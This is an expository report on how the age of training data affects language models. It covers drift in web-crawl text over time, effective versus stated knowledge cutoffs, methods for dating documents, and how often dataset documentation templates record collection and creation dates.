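ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

The subtraction is necessary because text from some years is easier to predict than text from others. Thomas and colleagues found that web documents had become longer and more compressible since 2013, which suggests that newer text is easier to predict. Suppose a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.10 on text from both 2015 and 2022, and a model trained on text from 2022 has a loss of 2.95 on the same 2022 text. Although the older model's loss is the same for both years, its excess loss on the 2022 text is 0.15, which means its perplexity is about 16%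 higher than the newer model's.

In all three collections, excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was also larger when a model trained on an earlier year was tested on a later one than the other way round. A likely reason is that people in 2022 still wrote about the events of 2015, but text from 2015 contains nothing about later events such as the pandemic.

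In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained it on one snapshot at a time, in order, and tested it after each one. Compared with a model trained on all the snapshots together, its loss was on average 0.08 higher on text from earlier snapshots (about 9% higher perplexity) and 0.15 higher on text from later ones (about 16% higher perplexity).

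Some of that difference arises because the model had already trained on the earlier snapshots, even if it later forgot part of them. Thomas and colleagues trained each model on only a single year, and the models still predicted later years less well than earlier ones.

Thomas and colleagues also measured how much the content of the pages had changed since 2013. They converted each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the lists for each year. Over the whole period, the average within one collection changed by about as much as the averages for DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC differed in 2013. Choosing different years can therefore change the training text about as much as choosing a different collection.

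Some of this change came from how pages were collected. The largest yearly shift in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to add pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of different sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections. A developer with only the dates would see a jump in 2017 and might think that people had started writing about different things. As with the hospital's new record system, the developer would also need a record of how collection changed to explain the jump.

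### AI-written text since late 2022

Thomas and colleagues ran a program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. They left out DCLM-Baseline because it ends in 2022. In both datasets, the estimate was flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of four expressions typical of language models, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

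Both measures are indirect. Detection programs make mistakes, and one of the four expressions, "as a large language model", also appears in articles that people write about chatbots. Still, the timing is hard to explain without AI-written text. The other changes in web text began long before 2022, so AI-written text can't be their main cause, though it may have accelerated them in recent years.

A page that a crawler downloaded in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT, whatever date appears on the page. Developers can avoid such text by using snapshots from before December 2022, but they will miss everything people have written since. Later snapshots mix pages from before and after ChatGPT's release, and the collection date can't be used to separate them.

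### Old function names and new documentation

A model's training text usually includes answers to the same question from different periods. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) gives the example of who is president of the United States, for which the training data probably includes the answers George Washington, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The older answers remain in the data alongside newer ones, so a model can give an outdated answer even if its training data includes text written after the answer changed.

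The same problem arises when the makers of a programming library rename or remove a function. Suppose they rename one in 2022, and a developer trains a model on text up to 2024 that has 900 pages with the old name and 100 with the new one. If the model reproduces the names in proportion, it suggests the old name nine times out of ten, which makes the user's program fail. If each page has a date, the developer can give pages from before the change a tenth of their usual weight. The old name then counts for 90 pages and the new one for 100, so the model would suggest the new name slightly more often.

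Li and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the official documentation of two Python libraries, along with answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and its sister site for mathematics. They compared a model trained each month on only the newest snapshot with one trained on all snapshots so far in equal shares, a method called replay. The table shows how much each model's loss exceeded that of a model trained on all the snapshots together.

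| Text | Newest only, same period | Newest only, later periods | Equal shares, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The model trained on the newest snapshots did as well as the comparison model on PyTorch documentation from its own period, but its perplexity was about 19% higher on later versions. For NumPy, it did equally well on documentation from its own period and on later versions. Old web pages made predictions worse for PyTorch but better for NumPy. Li and colleagues point out that PyTorch appeared only in 2016, so the earliest snapshots contain nothing about it, whereas NumPy dates from 1995 and is most prominent in the older snapshots.

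The figures measure how well a model predicts documentation, not how often it recommends a function that no longer works. A model could have a high loss because the wording changed while the functions stayed the same. But the difference between the two libraries suggests that a single rule for discarding old pages would suit one and harm the other.

Li and colleagues updated a model every month, spending half of the training on the new snapshot of web text and half on older ones. For web text in general, this model did about as well on old text as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years. It did slightly better on new text and needed 62% less computing. The method only works if the developer has kept each month's snapshot separate.

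The case for recent data is stronger for labelled examples. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to identify the type of programming error behind a reported security vulnerability. With the same number of labelled examples, a model trained only on the most recent year was on average 2.6 percentage points more accurate in the next year than one trained on examples from all earlier years. Training on recent examples gave higher average accuracy in all 20 combinations of test year and number of labels.

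### How long a test score stays useful

Developers usually report one score for a test, even if its questions come from many years. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026, on two sets of dated questions. On questions about news from 2007 to 2020, both versions scored higher on newer articles. When asked which papers were cited in scientific texts from 2012 to 2025, they scored lower on newer texts. A single average would hide both trends. Neither trend necessarily shows that the model's knowledge is out of date, because the questions probably fall mostly within its training period and newer papers may be harder to match.

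They then asked how well old scores predict new ones. They took 13 open models, tested six of them both with and without extended reasoning, and scored all 19 variants on 12 sets of dated questions. Their predictions of a model's score for the next year were off by 3.1 percentage points on average when based on the average of all earlier years, and by 2.0 when based on only the latest year.

Averaging scores from past years can be a poor way to choose between models. One test asks models to sort arXiv papers by subject from the title alone. Thomas and colleagues made predictions for 11 years, and the average over past years favoured the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in all of them. In 10 of those years, the best model was a version of Qwen3 less than half that size. Older years, in which Llama had done better, still dominated the average.

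Scores on programming problems became outdated much faster. On LiveCodeBench, which adds new problems every month, predicting a model's score from the average of all past months gave a mean error of 15.5 points, compared with 8.5 points when predicting from the latest month alone. Models may have seen the older problems in training, which would make the older scores too high. But when Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training cutoff, predicting from the latest month still reduced the error by 39%.

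### Whether web search makes training dates unimportant

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. Outdated training text, such as a page naming a company's 2015 director, may seem unimportant if the model can read a current page about the company.

A model can copy information from the text it is given, even if it never learned that information in training. An early experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues supports this. They gave two models 10,000 questions about news articles from 2009, together with the articles. One model was trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other on news up to the end of 2009, and both had an F1 of 0.47. They also found that perplexity on new words, such as "Novichok", fell from 695 at the first mention in an article to 76 at the second, as long as the first mention was still in the stretch of text that the model could use.

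But the two models in the first experiment were only a year apart, and the researchers had already found the right article for them. A search tool has to find that article and may return an old page instead. Even Jiang and colleagues' web lookup, designed to find current answers, was wrong about one time in ten.

Limiting a search tool to pages from a certain period does not reliably exclude later information. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcome of company takeovers, which requires keeping them from seeing anything published after the forecast date. It describes such limits as notoriously hard to enforce, because websites keep editing their pages, news outlets update their stories, and search providers add live information to the results. Edits can also make old information look recent. If a company changes one line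 of a page in 2026, an outdated paragraph from 2015 may then appear under the new date.

The search tool may also have its own training period. Many systems find documents with a retriever, a model trained to identify texts relevant to a question. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that retrievers trained only on successive batches of new data adapted to new trends but got worse at finding older cases. Mixing older examples into each new batch worked best, much as it did for Li and colleagues' language models on general web text.

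Web search also helps little with tasks that don't depend on looking up a fact. A model that sorts tweets by party needs to have learned how politicians wrote in the year the tweets were posted, and it can't learn that from a page that names the current president.

Even when a search succeeds, the training date can help settle a conflict between the page it returns and the model's answer. Suppose a model was trained on text from 2025 that names a company's new director, and the search returns a page from 2015 with the old name. The model's answer is better. If the model's training text about the company ends in 2015 and the page is from 2025, the page is better. A system that always uses the same source gets one of these cases wrong. To choose correctly, it needs dates for both the page and the training text behind the model's answer.

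## Web crawls and the knowledge cutoffs of language models

Much of the text used to train language models comes from web crawls, and a crawl's collection date can be correct but still misleading. A developer who trains a model on a 2023 crawl may announce a knowledge cutoff of 2023, even if most of the crawled pages on a subject describe the situation in 2019.

### How Common Crawl makes a snapshot

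Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month. *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes a crawl that ran from May 8 to May 21 and saved 2.16 billion pages. Each snapshot's name contains a year and a week number. For example, CC-MAIN-2025-47 is the crawl of November 6 to 19, 2025 (Vaughan, *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*, 2025). A developer who keeps these names therefore knows to within two weeks when the crawler downloaded each page, and the snapshot's index gives the exact time. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists the index's most useful columns, but none of them gives the date the page was written.

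A snapshot is a sample of the web, not a record of what changed on it that month. Common Crawl tries to make each one representative and also returns often to popular pages. In May 2026, 668 million pages, about 31%, were at addresses the crawler had never visited before. The rest may or may not have changed since its last visit. Even a new address doesn't guarantee new text, because the crawler may have found a page from 2015 for the first time.

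A snapshot can contain several versions of the same article, for example because other websites have copied it. Suppose one website copied Wikipedia's article about a company in 2017, another copied it in 2020, and neither has updated its copy. A crawl in 2023 saves both copies along with the current article. All three have a collection date of 2023, but only the Wikipedia article has the current director's name. If the developer combines 20 snapshots and each contains all three pages, the training data has 40 outdated versions and at most 20 current ones.

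### Which version of Wikipedia a model matches

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured in *Dated Data* how far older copies of documents in web crawls shift a model's knowledge toward earlier dates. They distinguish a model's stated cutoff, the last date of training data that its developer announces, from its effective cutoff for a source, the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. The effective cutoff can differ between sources, such as Wikipedia and tax law.

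They took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, collected the version of each that was online in every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of each version's first 512 tokens. Perplexity is low for text that a model predicts well, which usually includes wording that appeared often in its training data. If the training data contains the 2019 version of an article many times and the 2023 version once, the 2019 wording will usually have the lower perplexity.

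For each month, the team discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and averaged the rest. To compare models with each other, they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

Suppose a model's average perplexity is highest, at 12, for the versions from January 2017, lowest, at 10, for those from June 2019, and 10.5 for the latest versions, from April 2023. The relative perplexities are then 1, 0 and 0.25, and the effective cutoff is June 2019. The rescaling removes the size of the difference, so a shallow dip looks as deep as any other. The curve is also often nearly flat around its lowest point, and Cheng and colleagues advise treating the result as a range of dates.

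The table shows what they found for models whose training data is public or at least described.

| Model | Wikipedia copy included | Newest web crawl | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None | February 2023 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | January 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| OLMo | March 2023 | June 2023 | Early 2020 |

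RedPajama's developers added a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model matched articles from almost four years earlier. Anyone who saw that copy listed in the documentation could reasonably have expected answers from 2023.

The result did not depend on model size. Versions of Pythia with 460 million to 12 billion parameters all had their lowest perplexity in the same month. The method also worked with far fewer articles. The estimates stayed the same with 100 a month and became unreliable only at 50.

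Newspapers rarely rewrite an article every month, so news needs a slightly different test. The team took 500 *New York Times* articles from each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and looked for when perplexity began to rise. For models whose crawls ended in 2020, perplexity rose early that year, as expected. A stated cutoff can therefore be accurate for news but years off for an encyclopedia that people keep revising.

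A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still have learned about later events from news articles. But where a Wikipedia article changed between 2019 and 2023, the model is more likely to reproduce the older wording.

### Old copies and failed deduplication

To find out why the dates differed, Cheng and colleagues searched almost 4 trillion tokens of training data for copies of the 5,000 articles. They counted a document as a copy if editing less than 20% of its characters would turn it into some version of the article, and they assigned it to the month of the closest version.

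In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the copies of Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. They came mostly from web crawls, and even recent crawls contained versions going back to 2016. The model's perplexity was lowest on versions from around mid-2019, which were the most numerous. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies of the articles still got in from other sites.

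Developers normally remove duplicates before training, but many tools look for identical passages, and two copies of an article often differ in trivial ways, such as spacing or citation numbers. C4's developers had removed any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once, yet Cheng and colleagues still found pairs with the same three sentences. Other copies survived even though they were identical.

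Better deduplication would not necessarily make a model more current. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times to give those articles more weight. When Pythia's developers trained a second version on deduplicated data, the extra copies were gone and the model's effective cutoff was earlier. A program that compares only text cannot tell which version is newest. If each copy were labeled with the date of its wording, the developer could set the program to keep the latest one.

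### A model's "current year" from its verbs

A different method estimates a single date for all of a model's pretraining data. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2040 there will", so a model trained on their text also learns roughly when the past ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives models the words "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on up to 2050. For each year, it compares the total probability that the next word is "was" or "were" with the total for "is", "are" and "will". The model's "current year" is the first year in which the past forms are less likely than the others.

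The team tried this on 13 models that had not yet been fine-tuned and compared it with the perplexity method. Some of the results follow.

| Model | Training data ends | Perplexity of Wikipedia versions | Verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| FalconRW 7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
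| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

The verb estimate was off by 0.85 years on average, and the perplexity estimate by 2.71 years. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error only to 0.75 years, and for OLMo 2 7B it produced an estimate of January 2029.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the perplexity method, which was designed to date a model's version of one source, not its newest data. Its estimate for Pythia, March 2020, counts here as an error of six months but exactly matches the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The 13 models are also not 13 independent cases, since five were trained on the Pile and three are versions of Llama 3 with the same cutoff. The reference dates are uncertain too. Cheng and colleagues date RedPajama's newest crawl to January 2023 and OLMo's to June,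 while van Adrichem and colleagues date the end of OLMo's data to February or March and RedPajama's to June. Using the other set of dates would hardly change the averages, but the two teams disagree even though the models' training data is open.

The verb estimate depends on what the text treats as past, so the developer's choice of data can change it. OLMo 2's developers trained it first on general web text and then on a smaller, curated collection. The 7B model's "current year" was 2022 after the web text and 2024 after the curated text. Counting how often each verb form followed "In [year] there" in samples of the two collections gave 2020 for the web text and 2024 for the curated text.

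In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched OLMo 2's main pretraining collection for 14-word passages from US Federal Reserve documents. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none of those released from 2023 on. The last match, a statement from November 2, 2022, gives another date for the model, a year before its stated cutoff of December 2023. The collection had passages from almost all of the Fed's short statements up to 2022 but from only 69 of the 183 sets of minutes. Some text may be present in another form, so these counts are a minimum. Still, a user who relied on the stated cutoff could be wrong by a year about the Fed and by five years about the wording of Wikipedia.

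### Why asking the model is unreliable

A user could also ask a chatbot for its cutoff, though the answer depends mostly on fine-tuning. Van Adrichem and colleagues took a small version of OLMo 2 and added 200 to every year in its fine-tuning examples. The model then gave the current year as 2223. Its verb tenses still implied 2022, because its use of tense came from pretraining.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) compares models' answers about their cutoff dates with the developers' dates and with estimates from testing the models on recent events. Where the test gives two dates for a model, the table lists the later one.

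| Model | Developer's date | Model's answer | Estimate from events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | None | September 2023 | July 2024 |

The models' answers are nine months to two years too early. This may be partly because text about any period keeps accumulating for years afterwards, so a model's training data contains less about the last months before its cutoff than about earlier months.

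Questions about events have their own weakness, because a model can guess the answers. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth in a given quarter had exceeded 2%. A model with training data only up to 2011 had an AUROC of 0.60 for quarters from 2012 to 2024, compared with 0.5 for random guessing, although it could not have known any of the outcomes. They recommend comparing every model with one that certainly has not seen the answers.

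### Recovering the date of a web page

All these methods date a model after it has been trained. To prevent the problem before training, a developer needs to know when each document was written, and usually has to reconstruct that date.

Many web pages, though not all, have a publication date in their code or below the headline. Publishing software may replace that date after a small edit or when the site moves to a new system, so old text can appear recent. Web addresses are more stable, and many news sites put the date of publication in them. That date can be too early for some of the text, since an article at an address from 2015 may contain paragraphs that an editor added in 2023. Most addresses contain no date.

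Older crawls help to check both. If Common Crawl saved the same text in 2016, the text existed by then, though it may have been written years earlier. If a site has moved a page, the crawl history under the new address begins only after the move. Publishers can also withdraw their pages. Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from recent snapshots over copyright concerns, which is why Cheng and colleagues' news test stops in 2020.

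Combining the clues can narrow the range of possible dates. A page with 2015 in its address and an identical capture from 2016 was almost certainly written in one of those two years, even if the date below its headline is different. If the text in the 2023 crawl differs from the earlier capture, somebody has edited it, and the developer can compare the two versions.

### Federal Reserve minutes filed too early

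Arunkumar and colleagues found dating errors even in official documents, which should be easier to date. They wanted to simulate economic forecasts in which a language model reads only what the Fed had published by a given day, so they needed the date each document was released. The Fed releases a statement right after a decision, and since 2005 it has released the minutes of each meeting about three weeks later.

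In the raw files, 28 sets of minutes carried the date of a conference call between meetings, 3 to 66 days before their publication. A simulated forecast for one of those dates would have used minutes that nobody outside the Fed could yet read. Eight statements were also dated one day too early. Another 24 sets of minutes were at first missing from the collection because their file names did not follow the usual pattern.

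The wrong dates were those of real events, so a check for impossible values alone would have missed them. The researchers found the errors by comparing the files with the Fed's index of releases and with the dates in the web addresses of its press releases. Few sources on the open web have such an index.

### Catalogue dates in Harvard's library

Professional cataloguers assign dates to books. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) checked the catalogue records of 1,075,899 Harvard Library volumes, most of them scanned by Google, and found a usable date for 729,604 (67.81%).

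The team treated a date as unusable if it was empty, was 9999 or contained a letter. Cataloguers write "18uu" when they know only the century, which is too vague for a count of books per year, but a developer who wants only text from before 1900 could still use it. The team also excluded periodicals, because their date fields usually give the years the whole series ran. If a journal ran from 1850 to 1900, its record doesn't show that a particular volume is from 1872.

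"Usable" means only that the date has the right form. Cargnelutti and colleagues did not compare the dates with the title pages. Even a correct publication date can differ from the date the text was written, because a reprint from 1900 may contain a work from 1750, or an old work may have a new introduction.

Researchers who train models only on old text have looked for modern pages in their data, because a few can give a model knowledge it should not have. For a model of Polish up to 1918, Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked 3,978 scans from less reliable parts of the Internet Archive. Thirteen came from lending collections, which hold modern editions, and 27 were uploads with no statement of rights. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of these 40. Another library's catalogue classified works by literary period, so a translation of Proust from the late 1930s could pass as older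 literature.

Kocur therefore also searched the text for modern words, modern spellings and phrases that contain a year. These clues can mislead as well:

- A scanning program had misread the year 1289 in an old encyclopedia as 1989.
- A newspaper from 1908 mentioned 1968, because a loan would run until then.
- "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914.

Kocur excluded a document on weaker clues only when several clues agreed. The library that classified works by period still contributes some text that certainly dates from after 1918. That text makes up 0.04% of the whole collection, and the upper bound for post-1918 text from this library is 0.38%.

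Old books can also contain newer text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that modern libraries, including Harvard's, had added to scanned books. For *Lüshi-1840* (2026), researchers re-dated 14,934 classical Chinese books and kept 12,262 for a model with a cutoff of 1840. A later check found at least four books from after 1840, which make up only 0.05% of the text. It also found a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. No single date would be right for that book, since its main text and its notes come from different centuries.

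### What developers announce

Developers of commercial models rarely publish dates for individual documents or sources. They usually give one date for the whole model, and some give none. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tested models from eight providers, found no stated cutoff for four of them. *Re-Search* (2026) lists January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4 and August 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it had to rely on the company's public summary of training content, which gave a date of about May 2025. An outside test of the model's behaviour suggested July.

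Anthropic distinguishes the training data cutoff, when the data ends, from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both dates and September 1 for the model's release. The page doesn't explain how the company determines the reliable date.

Anthropic's page for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives February 2025 as the reliable knowledge cutoff and July 2025, five months later, as the training data cutoff. The later material may come from sources other than the public web, since the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* dates the web data to February 2025 and also mentions data from contractors, users and Anthropic itself. But *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an Anthropic help page for ordinary users, gives July 2025 as the model's "knowledge cutoff". A reader who sees only that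 page would overestimate how current the model is.

The newest pages give less detail. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a single date, June 2026, for all four current models, from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the company's Transparency Hub for both cutoffs. The hub's training data entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe the kinds of data used but include neither cutoff (Anthropic, 2026).

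The distinction is useful because people use cutoffs for different purposes. Someone who wants current tax advice needs a cautious early date, with the model's knowledge fairly complete up to that point. A researcher testing whether a model can predict events needs a date late enough that the model was trained on nothing after it. For the researcher, even a training data cutoff may be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. The model's responses denied any later knowledge, but the paper's tests indicate that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The paper recommends the release date as the only strict limit, if the developer doesn't change the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

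Neither of Anthropic's dates would have revealed RedPajama's problem with Wikipedia. To reveal it, a developer would have to publish dates for each major source, or at least the share of text written in each year.

### Putting the date into the training text

A developer who has the dates can also include them in the training text, for example by starting each document with a line such as "Year: 2015". The model could then learn to associate one director with 2015 and another with 2024, instead of learning both as competing answers to the same question.

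Some direct evidence for this comes from a 2022 study by Dhingra and colleagues, cited by Arunkumar and colleagues. Models in the study recalled facts that change over time more accurately when they had learned from text with its date attached. The study predates today's much larger models.

The best recent experiment tested places rather than dates. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of news. For one model in each pair, every article began with its web address, country and continent. The other model was trained on the articles alone. They then asked both models questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and specified the country.

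| Measure | Model size | Trained without places | Trained with places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer switched correctly with the country | 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| The same | 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The improvement is real but small, and making the model larger helped more than adding place names. On a simpler measure, the share of right answers for one country at a time, the models trained with places scored 6.7 points higher at the smaller size and 9.2 points higher at the larger. But the researchers named the country only for the models trained with places, so the gain doesn't come from training alone. The news collection also had a publication year for each article, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not include it in the text. Adding years may help in the same way as adding countries, but they did not test this.

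Adding the date only after pretraining seems to be a weak substitute. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with the current year in its instructions, then changed that year to each of 351 others. The model named the new year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but used the matching verb tense in only 1.7%. A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, always named the right year and used the matching tense in 53.3% of cases. Telling a chatbot today's date therefore helps it state the date, but may not change the associations it learned from undated text. The study didn't include a model pretrained on dated documents, so it doesn't show whether that would work better.

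The benefit would also depend on labelling pages with the date they were written. If a developer labels every page with its collection date instead, the model learns from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia in a 2023 crawl that the old director still ran the company in 2023. For pages without a reliable writing date, it would be safer to write "date unknown", or to give the collection date and label it as the collection date.

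## Dataset documentation templates and how often the date field is filled in

Working out when someone wrote a web page or a library book is hard, and the answer often stays uncertain. Dataset makers can save others much of this work by recording dates as they build the dataset. Since 2018, researchers and industry groups have published several documentation templates with a field for at least one date. But few people have to use them, and in two audits only about one in five popular datasets had a collection period where the auditors looked.

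### Datasheets, Data Cards and data statements

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models its questionnaire on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. In the section on collection, dataset creators state when they collected the data and whether the content dates from the same period. If it doesn't, as in a recent crawl of old news articles, they also state when the content was created.

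For a dataset of company pages like the 2015 page crawled in 2023, a good answer would be "crawled in March 2023, written between 2015 and 2023". The datasheet separates creation from collection more clearly than any of the other questionnaires. But it has no question about when annotators added the labels. Its labelling section covers what they did, whether the raw data was kept and whether the software they used is available. Even a complete datasheet might therefore not explain why a page and its label name different directors.

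Some datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain links to images on the web instead of the images themselves, so every user downloads a separate copy, and an image may have changed or disappeared by then. Each copy has its own collection date, which the dataset's makers can't know in advance. The datasheet partly covers this with a question about whether linked material will stay the same and whether an archived version exists.

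The Data Card, a similar template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, has a field for the months when collection began and ended, which the dataset's makers fill in separately for each source. If a dataset combines a crawl from 2023 with a newspaper archive bought in 2019, the card records both dates, whereas a single range of "2019 to 2023" would not show which part is older. The card also has fields for the release date, the last update and the next planned one, but none for when the content was created. The long section on labelling has space for the annotators' languages, locations and genders, but not for when they worked.

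If a template doesn't ask when the data was labelled, a team can add that question. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a method for writing new questions, in which a team considers who, what, when, where and why at each stage of a dataset's life. Considering "when" at the labelling stage leads to this question. Google now presents the 2022 template as a historical example that may not reflect how people currently write Data Cards.

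Bender and Friedman designed the data statement in 2018 for collections of text and speech. It mainly describes the people involved, such as the speakers and annotators. Its "speech situation" element includes when and where people spoke or wrote. The data statement therefore records a creation date but has no separate field for the collection date, the reverse of the Data Card.

### Dates that a program can read

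Datasheets are readable, but a program can't easily search thousands of them. Suppose a developer wants only text from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. If every dataset listed its collection dates in a standard field, a program could find the suitable ones in seconds.

Schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages to search engines, is one of several standards with date fields. Its "temporalCoverage" property gives the period that the content describes, such as 2011 for a census of that year. For measurements and surveys, this is usually also when the data was created, but for text it may not be. An article written in 2015 about the First World War covers 1914 to 1918. Schema.org also has "dateCreated", which is easy to misread because on a dataset's page it gives the date the dataset was created, not the dates of the records in it.

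DCAT, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for data catalogues, has a similar property for the period a dataset covers, and others for its release and update dates. A catalogue can also link a dataset to the activity that produced it and record when that activity started and ended. A cataloguer could therefore describe crawling and labelling as separate activities with their own dates.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards for data that businesses buy and share. The standards include the date the supplier issued the dataset, the date of the previous version and a range of dates for "data generation". That range is clear for sensor readings, but for a web crawl, one supplier might give the years when people wrote the pages and another the weeks when the crawler ran.

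Croissant is a format for describing machine learning datasets. It builds on schema.org and covers a dataset's files and columns as well as the dataset as a whole. An extension for responsible AI adds 20 fields, including "dataCollectionTimeframe" for the collection period.

As an example, take an invented dataset of 1,000 web pages about company directors. Their authors wrote them between 2015 and early 2023, a crawler copied them in the first two weeks of March 2023, annotators labelled them in June 2024, and the makers published the dataset in January 2025. The part of its Croissant file that concerns dates could look like this:

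```json
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "CompanyPages",
  "temporalCoverage": "2015-01/2023-03",
  "rai:dataCollectionTimeframe": ["2023-03-01", "2023-03-14"],
  "datePublished": "2025-01-20",
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "name": "pages",
    "field": [
      {"@type": "cr:Field", "name": "written",  "dataType": "sc:Date"},
      {"@type": "cr:Field", "name": "crawled",  "dataType": "sc:DateTime"},
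      {"@type": "cr:Field", "name": "labelled", "dataType": "sc:Date"}
    ]
  }]
}
```

The upper part describes the whole dataset. A program can use it to determine that the crawl took place after ChatGPT's release, so some pages may contain AI-written text. The date of labeling is missing, as Croissant's extension has six fields on annotation but none for when it happened. The publication date does show that annotators must have finished the first version by January 2025.

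The lower part lists three columns in the data for each page's own dates. Time-ordered tests and comparisons between years require these dates. The file only lists the columns, so the makers still have to fill them in.

The table shows what each template or standard can hold.

| Template or standard | Creation | Collection | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data Card | No | Yes, for each source | No |
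| Data statement | Yes | No | No |
| schema.org | Period described | No | No |
| DCAT | Period described | Through a linked activity | Through a linked activity |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Yes, as "generation" | Not separately | No |
| Croissant with its extension | Period described, or a column | Yes, or a column | Only as a column |

None of the templates has a field for the fourth date, when a developer trained a model on the data. That is reasonable, because one dataset can be used to train many models, and each model's training date belongs in that model's documentation.

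### One hundred popular datasets

Dataset creators don't always fill in the fields a template provides. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023) checked 25 popular datasets from each of four data repositories: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. They turned the datasheet's questions into a checklist and recorded whether each item appeared on the page where users get the data.

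Only 19 of the 100 pages gave the time frame of data collection. Twelve were on Kaggle (48% of its sample), three each on OpenML and UCI (12% each), and one on Hugging Face (4%).

The subjects of the datasets may explain part of Kaggle's lead. According to Rondina and colleagues' *Appendices for the Paper*, the collection date counted as present if it was clear when the data was collected. Kaggle's sample included COVID-19 case counts and a table called "Suicide Rates Overview 1985 to 2016", which are hard to describe without mentioning a period. Hugging Face's sample consisted mostly of language tests such as SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The makers of these tests had often published papers with more detail, but the audit deliberately excluded those papers.

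The readings date from February 2022, when Hugging Face had about a tenth as many datasets as when the study came out, so the 4% is a poor guide to the site today. The figure also represents only one dataset out of 25.

The audit was more lenient than the original question about time. Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and the second half of this one covers when the content was created. Rondina and colleagues checked only whether a collection period was given. They measured how complete the documentation was, not whether it was correct or sufficient. Under that rule, the range "2013 to 2014" would be enough for the COMPAS data, even though it doesn't reveal the cutoff error.

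### Fields that are part of a website's own form

The four websites differed even more on some other items. Rondina and colleagues attribute this to whether a website had a fixed place for the information, which was usually present if it did and almost always absent otherwise.

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links to papers that use the dataset | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
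| Licence | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Information about updates | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Collection period | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |

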